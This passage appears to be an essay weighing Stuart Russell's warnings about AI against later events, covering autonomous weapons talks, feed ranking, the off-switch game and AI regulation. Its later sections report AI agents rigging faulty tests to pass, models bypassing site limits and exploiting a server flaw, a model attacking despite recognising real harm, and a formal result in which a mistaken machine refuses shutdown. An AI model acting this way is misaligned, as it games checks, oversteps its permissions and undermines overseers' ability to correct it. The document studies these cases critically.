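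In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with a system called Lavender. It scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 of them. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked each target independently.

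If the officers' account is right, killing can scale even when a person must approve each target. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Russell's argument assumes that human approval slows killing down, but that is true only if the person takes time to decide.

Less public information is available about Iran. The Stop Killer Robots briefing says that reports have linked American military AI there to serious harm to civilians, and cites a March 2026 Bloomberg article about the use of AI to speed up operations. The briefing is referring to military AI in general and does not claim that a machine chose and attacked targets on its own.

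Scott was therefore right that AI would matter a great deal in military decisions and that Russell's lecture had left this out, but he was too hopeful about the result. The ban Russell wanted, on weapons that attack without supervision, would not cover a system like Lavender.

### The talks from 2021 to 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention has 128 member countries and takes decisions by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Review conferences take place about every five years, and the sixth opened on 13 December 2021, five days after Russell's lecture on warfare was broadcast. Many governments wanted to begin negotiating binding rules, but the conference agreed only to ten more days of talks in 2022.

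Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a resolution needs only a majority. In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a treaty by 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots*, 2024). The Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since.

| Date of vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
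|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The 2025 figures come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Support at the committee stage, where governments vote first, rose from 156 countries in 2025 to 163 in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

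These majorities make support for a treaty look stronger than it is. None of the resolutions ordered negotiations. The 2024 one stopped short of that because of vigorous opposition from a few countries, above all the United States, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) explains. Russia voted against the resolutions in 2023 and 2024, and China, Israel and Turkey abstained both times. American opposition to international rules on military AI has since hardened. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States voted against a broader resolution on military AI in November 2025, after supporting a similar one a year earlier. The United States said the text could lead to centralised global control over a critical technology.

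Meanwhile, a group of government experts in Geneva was drafting elements of a possible agreement. On 5 September 2026 it agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. New Vision's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the head of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

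### The conference of November 2026

The seventh review conference began on 16 November 2026 and was the last real chance to meet Guterres's deadline. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail what happened to that proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, but news reports describe the same outcome.

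Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, so delegates had to talk informally. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, these delegations conceded one phrase after another. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still called for governments to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by 3:30 the prohibitions were gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

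The final decision gives the expert group until 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus, and leaves open whether it will be binding. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States had wanted five more years of talks on optional guidelines. European diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before, which makes Scott's confidence in Western restraint look dated.

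Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. That deadline has effectively been missed, and the ban Russell called for is hardly closer than it was in December 2021.

### Are the older treaties a good guide?

The 1995 treaty on blinding lasers is the closest match among the three that encouraged Russell, because governments agreed it by consensus under this same convention. But no army depended on blinding lasers, whereas Russia and Ukraine are both trying to make their drones more autonomous while at war. The chemical weapons treaty relies on inspectors who can visit factories and test samples. Inspecting a Kargu would be harder, since a software update could remove the need for an operator's approval.

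The landmine treaty of 1997 shows how supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons might get around a veto. Talks that required consensus had failed to produce a ban on mines, so willing governments negotiated one elsewhere, without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty still led many armies to destroy their stocks. In 2025, however, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines to defend their borders. Ukraine said that it was suspending its obligations. About 160 countries remain, but those leaving are among the countries that feel most threatened, and a ban on autonomous weapons could fail in the same countries. Ukraine and all the leavers except Finland had abstained in the General Assembly's 2024 vote on autonomous weapons.

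Supporters have another route within the convention. If a majority of its members, at least 65, agree in writing, the Secretary-General must call a negotiating conference that any country can attend. By August 2026, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to the Stop Killer Robots briefing. That does not commit them to supporting such a conference, and Russia could still demand consensus once the conference met. Negotiating outside the convention would avoid that problem, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could stay away, as they did from the landmine treaty.

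## Keeping AI under human control, by design and by law

Russell's gravest warnings were about future machines, but he thought the standard model was already doing damage on social media. In his first lecture, quoted in the New Statesman, he said that designers set the algorithms that choose which posts people see to maximise clicks, expecting them to show users more of what they liked. The algorithms learned to change the users instead, because a predictable person is easier to supply with things to click on, and people with extreme preferences "seemed to be more predictable".

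Russell was more careful when he spoke to the World Economic Forum soon afterwards. He said the data that outsiders could study were "suggestive" but "not conclusive". The platforms did not share their data on trillions of interactions a week, even with Facebook's own oversight board. His claim that algorithms had learned to manipulate people came from mathematical models he and his colleagues had built.

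### Do ranked feeds change people?

To illustrate Russell's argument, suppose a user clicks on 30 per cent of moderate posts and 10 per cent of extreme ones, but after seeing ten extreme posts starts clicking on 60 per cent of them. Over 100 posts, a moderate feed gets 30 clicks. An extreme feed gets 55, with one from the first ten posts and 54 from the other 90. An algorithm that maximises only the next click would never show the first extreme post, so Russell's argument applies only to algorithms that maximise clicks over the long run. In 2019, Google researchers described testing such an algorithm on YouTube, but platforms have published little about how long a period their feeds optimise for.

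In the largest field experiment on polarisation, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not measurably change, the team reported in *Science* in 2023. Critics later pointed out that Meta had adjusted its normal ranking during the study to limit misinformation, so the comparison feed contained less of it than usual.

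An experiment on X, published in *Nature* in February 2026, suggests another reason for that result. Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the ranking on moved users' opinions to the right on several issues, but turning it off did not move them back. Users had started following conservative activists whom the algorithm showed them, and kept following them after it was turned off. If feeds have lasting effects, an experiment that takes the algorithm away from people who have used it for years would find little change. However, the ranking did not make users dislike the other party more, so the shift was to the right rather than towards both extremes.

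Hostile posts seem to affect how people feel about their political opponents. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing them more or fewer posts hostile to the other party shifted their feelings toward that party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Smitha Milli and colleagues had found that the platform's own ranking amplified hostile posts, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

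Russell was therefore right that feeds can change people's opinions, but the measured effects are modest, and none of these experiments tested his central claim that feeds make users more predictable. Better data may come from the European Union, where approved researchers have been able to apply for large platforms' internal data since October 2025.

### The off-switch calculation

Russell's remedy is the assistance game, in which the machine starts with a set of probabilities about how much the person values different outcomes and updates them as it watches what the person does and says. Russell notes in his essay that this uncertainty makes a difference only if the machine can still get information from the person. A machine that can learn no more about what people want may as well average the possibilities and pursue the result as a fixed objective.

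*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, applies this to shutting a machine down. Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. The machine can also propose the action and let the person veto it. If the person always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The machine gains 4 by leaving the off switch in the person's hands, and it does so in pursuit of its own goal.

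People make mistakes, though. If the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, the good action goes ahead only 1 − *e* of the time and the bad one goes ahead *e* of the time. Deferring is then worth

8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e*

which beats 4 only while *e* is below one third. The limit tightens as the machine grows more confident that the action is good:

| Machine's estimate of the chance of harm | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
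|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | none |

A machine in the bottom row is certain of its objective, like machines in the standard model. It gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and does worse by deferring to an imperfect one.

The table also shows the main objection to the proposal. As a machine learns, it moves down the rows and has less reason to accept correction. That is harmless if it has learned correctly, but Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a machine with mistaken assumptions can ignore an instruction to shut down. Suppose the true chance of harm is 20 per cent and the machine puts it at 1 per cent. It will refuse to consult a person who errs 5 per cent of the time, even though consulting that person would actually be worth 3.4 more than acting alone.

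Russell replies in *Human Compatible* that the machine's starting beliefs must not rule out any preferences a person might have. Evidence will then lead it towards the truth, and people have less need of a veto over a machine that is confident because it is right. This answer is incomplete, because the machine also needs a correct account of how behaviour reveals preferences. Russell's own essay shows how easily that account can be wrong, with the example of a machine that assumes people are perfectly rational, watches someone lose at chess and concludes that they wanted to lose. Under his design, engineers do not have to write down everything people care about, but they do have to describe how people make mistakes.

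### How developers built the leading models

The companies instead used human judgments to train their models. After a language model has learned to predict text, people compare its answers and say which are better. Developers train a second network to predict these judgments, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Russell described this to the World Economic Forum in 2023 as saying "Bad Dog" whenever the system misbehaved and hoping that it would learn.

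The method uses human behaviour as evidence of human preferences, in line with Russell's third principle, but it does not keep the uncertainty about those preferences that his second principle requires. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, explains that a model trained to give highly rated single answers has little incentive to ask what the user meant. Raters can also be fooled, so the training may reward deception. In effect this is still the standard model, with an objective that developers estimate from ratings instead of writing by hand.

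Russell also came to think that language models might have goals nobody had given them. In his essay the dangerous objectives were ones "that we ourselves have inserted". By 2023 he thought it reasonable to assume that a model trained to imitate people would pick up human goals, since people write in order to persuade, to win office or to find a partner. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which kept urging a journalist to leave his wife even after he asked to talk about rakes instead. Russell admitted there were other explanations. If he is right, removing fixed objectives from the design would not be enough, because a model can still learn them from its training text.

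### Cheating and trespassing

The best evidence on whether current systems pursue high scores on a measure instead of its purpose comes from research on this behaviour, called reward hacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, four-fifths of which used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

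| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before seeing any teammate's work | 33% |
| After seeing only honest work | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| In a network of 256, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |

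The 33 per cent result bears most directly on Russell's diagnosis. Vaid traced it to one sentence in the team instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. Telling agents the measure led many of them to pursue it, even though they could still see the rule against doing so.

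The spread of cheating from agent to agent fits Russell's account less well. A teammate's cheat supplied a working method as well as apparent permission, and language models generally copy examples. Cheating was not inevitable either, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival.

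Similar behaviour has occurred outside experiments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee requirement that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

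Anthropic considered some earlier incidents in cybersecurity exercises more serious. In an assessment published that September, it reported that its researchers had edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. The models never strayed from the exercises they had been given, and in some cases they tried to stop. Gardels reports in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that an OpenAI model also broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

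These cases support Russell against Pinker, who doubted that a brilliant machine would blunder through misunderstanding. Mythos 5 identified the possible harm and continued its task. The cases are much weaker evidence for Russell's view that the standard model makes losing control almost inevitable, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and some models held back. They also don't show whether his remedy would work, because none of the systems was built as an assistance game.

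### Attempts to build the alternative

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A simulated builder working alone completed 71 per cent of the house in 200 moves. Together, the builder and assistant completed 80 per cent, with the builder making 158 moves. The assistant also learned from corrections. When a real player removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the rest of the row. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models the same way, instead of with human ratings.

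*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models without retraining them. The system lists and weights several things a user might mean. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the inconvenience to the user. This extends the off-switch calculation to ordinary requests. On a household planning task, the system satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, against 44 per cent for a model trained specially to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the harder they reasoned, the opposite of what Russell would want.

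In those tests, another language model played the user, and the system's uncertainty is in a program wrapped around the model, not in the model's own aims. Nobody has yet shown that an assistance game keeps a highly capable system willing to be switched off. Russell may think there is too little time to find out. Gardels quotes him as saying that most people he talks to believe AI will escape control before researchers can solve the problem.

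### From the pause letter to the Paris Call

In the autumn of 2021 Russell asked for a code of conduct for researchers, legislation, treaties and a worldwide ban on machines impersonating people, according to The Guardian's *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’*. He compared algorithms to medicines, which had killed and injured hundreds of thousands of people before governments regulated them. In his essay, he predicted that companies would favour strict standards early on, because one firm's failure would damage the whole industry, but he was less hopeful about enforcement.

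In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter, along with Elon Musk and thousands of others, asking companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He said the purpose was to let regulation catch up. No leading company paused. In an interview reported by LBC, he said more bluntly that researchers with no answer to the problem of control should "stop doing the research".

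That July he proposed specific rules to a Senate subcommittee. People should have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, companies should have to withdraw systems that break the rules, and there should be a kill switch for any system that copies itself or breaks into other computers. The last rule would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

Governments took up the subject quickly but committed themselves to little. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed in a non-binding declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

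The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, which is the rule against impersonation that Russell wanted. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were also due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying them. In spring 2026, the European Parliament and national governments backed a new date of December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products.

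President Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to share safety test results for their most powerful models with the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states. Whitworth wrote that Trump had blocked states from regulating AI, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law.

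In 2024 Russell backed a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it. A weaker state law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to get approval before releasing a model.

The Paris Call of November 2026 is even weaker. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

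### Why companies did not slow down

Russell's account of commercial incentives is now nearly the opposite of his prediction. In December 2025 he told Whitworth about a conversation with the head of a leading AI company, whom he did not name. The executive called the competition an arms race that no company could leave, because its rivals would replace it. The executive said that only government could stop the race, and did not expect that to happen without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

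Company heads have since publicly said things similar to the private remark, which was relayed by a campaigner and would be weak evidence by itself. According to Gardels, Russell said that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both stated in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else did. Russell's prediction in his 2022 essay failed because he assumed that companies would fear a shared disaster more than falling behind. His doubts about enforcement have proved more accurate.

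Companies usually argue that strict rules hold back useful inventions. Google, quoted by Fortune (2023), accepted that AI needed regulation but wanted it to be proportionate and leave room for innovation. Russell answers that people board aeroplanes because strict regulation has made them safe. Strict regulation works for a mature technology with known ways of failing, but such rules are harder to write for AI, and in 2023 Russell himself was not ready to offer a full list.

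A more awkward objection is that strict rules favour the companies already in front. Writing for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski argued in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) that people should take Anthropic's warnings seriously but not let them become cover for entrenching American laboratories. In November 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory testing and government powers to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). California's law partly avoids this problem by exempting smaller developers, though one of them could still release a dangerous model.

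Trump argues that regulation would let China catch up. Russell told Whitworth that this rests on a false picture, because China makes companies submit their systems to rigorous government testing. China does have rules, but its testing is largely about what chatbots may say, and a country can censor its chatbots strictly while still racing to build more powerful ones. A limit on training would require both the US and China to accept it, and a way to check that they complied.

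Russell's preferred answer to the enforcement problem is a chip that checks whether software is safe before running it. This would stop people from using a dangerous model even if someone had copied it or built it in secret. But the chip would need a proof of safety to check, and nobody has produced one for a large language model.
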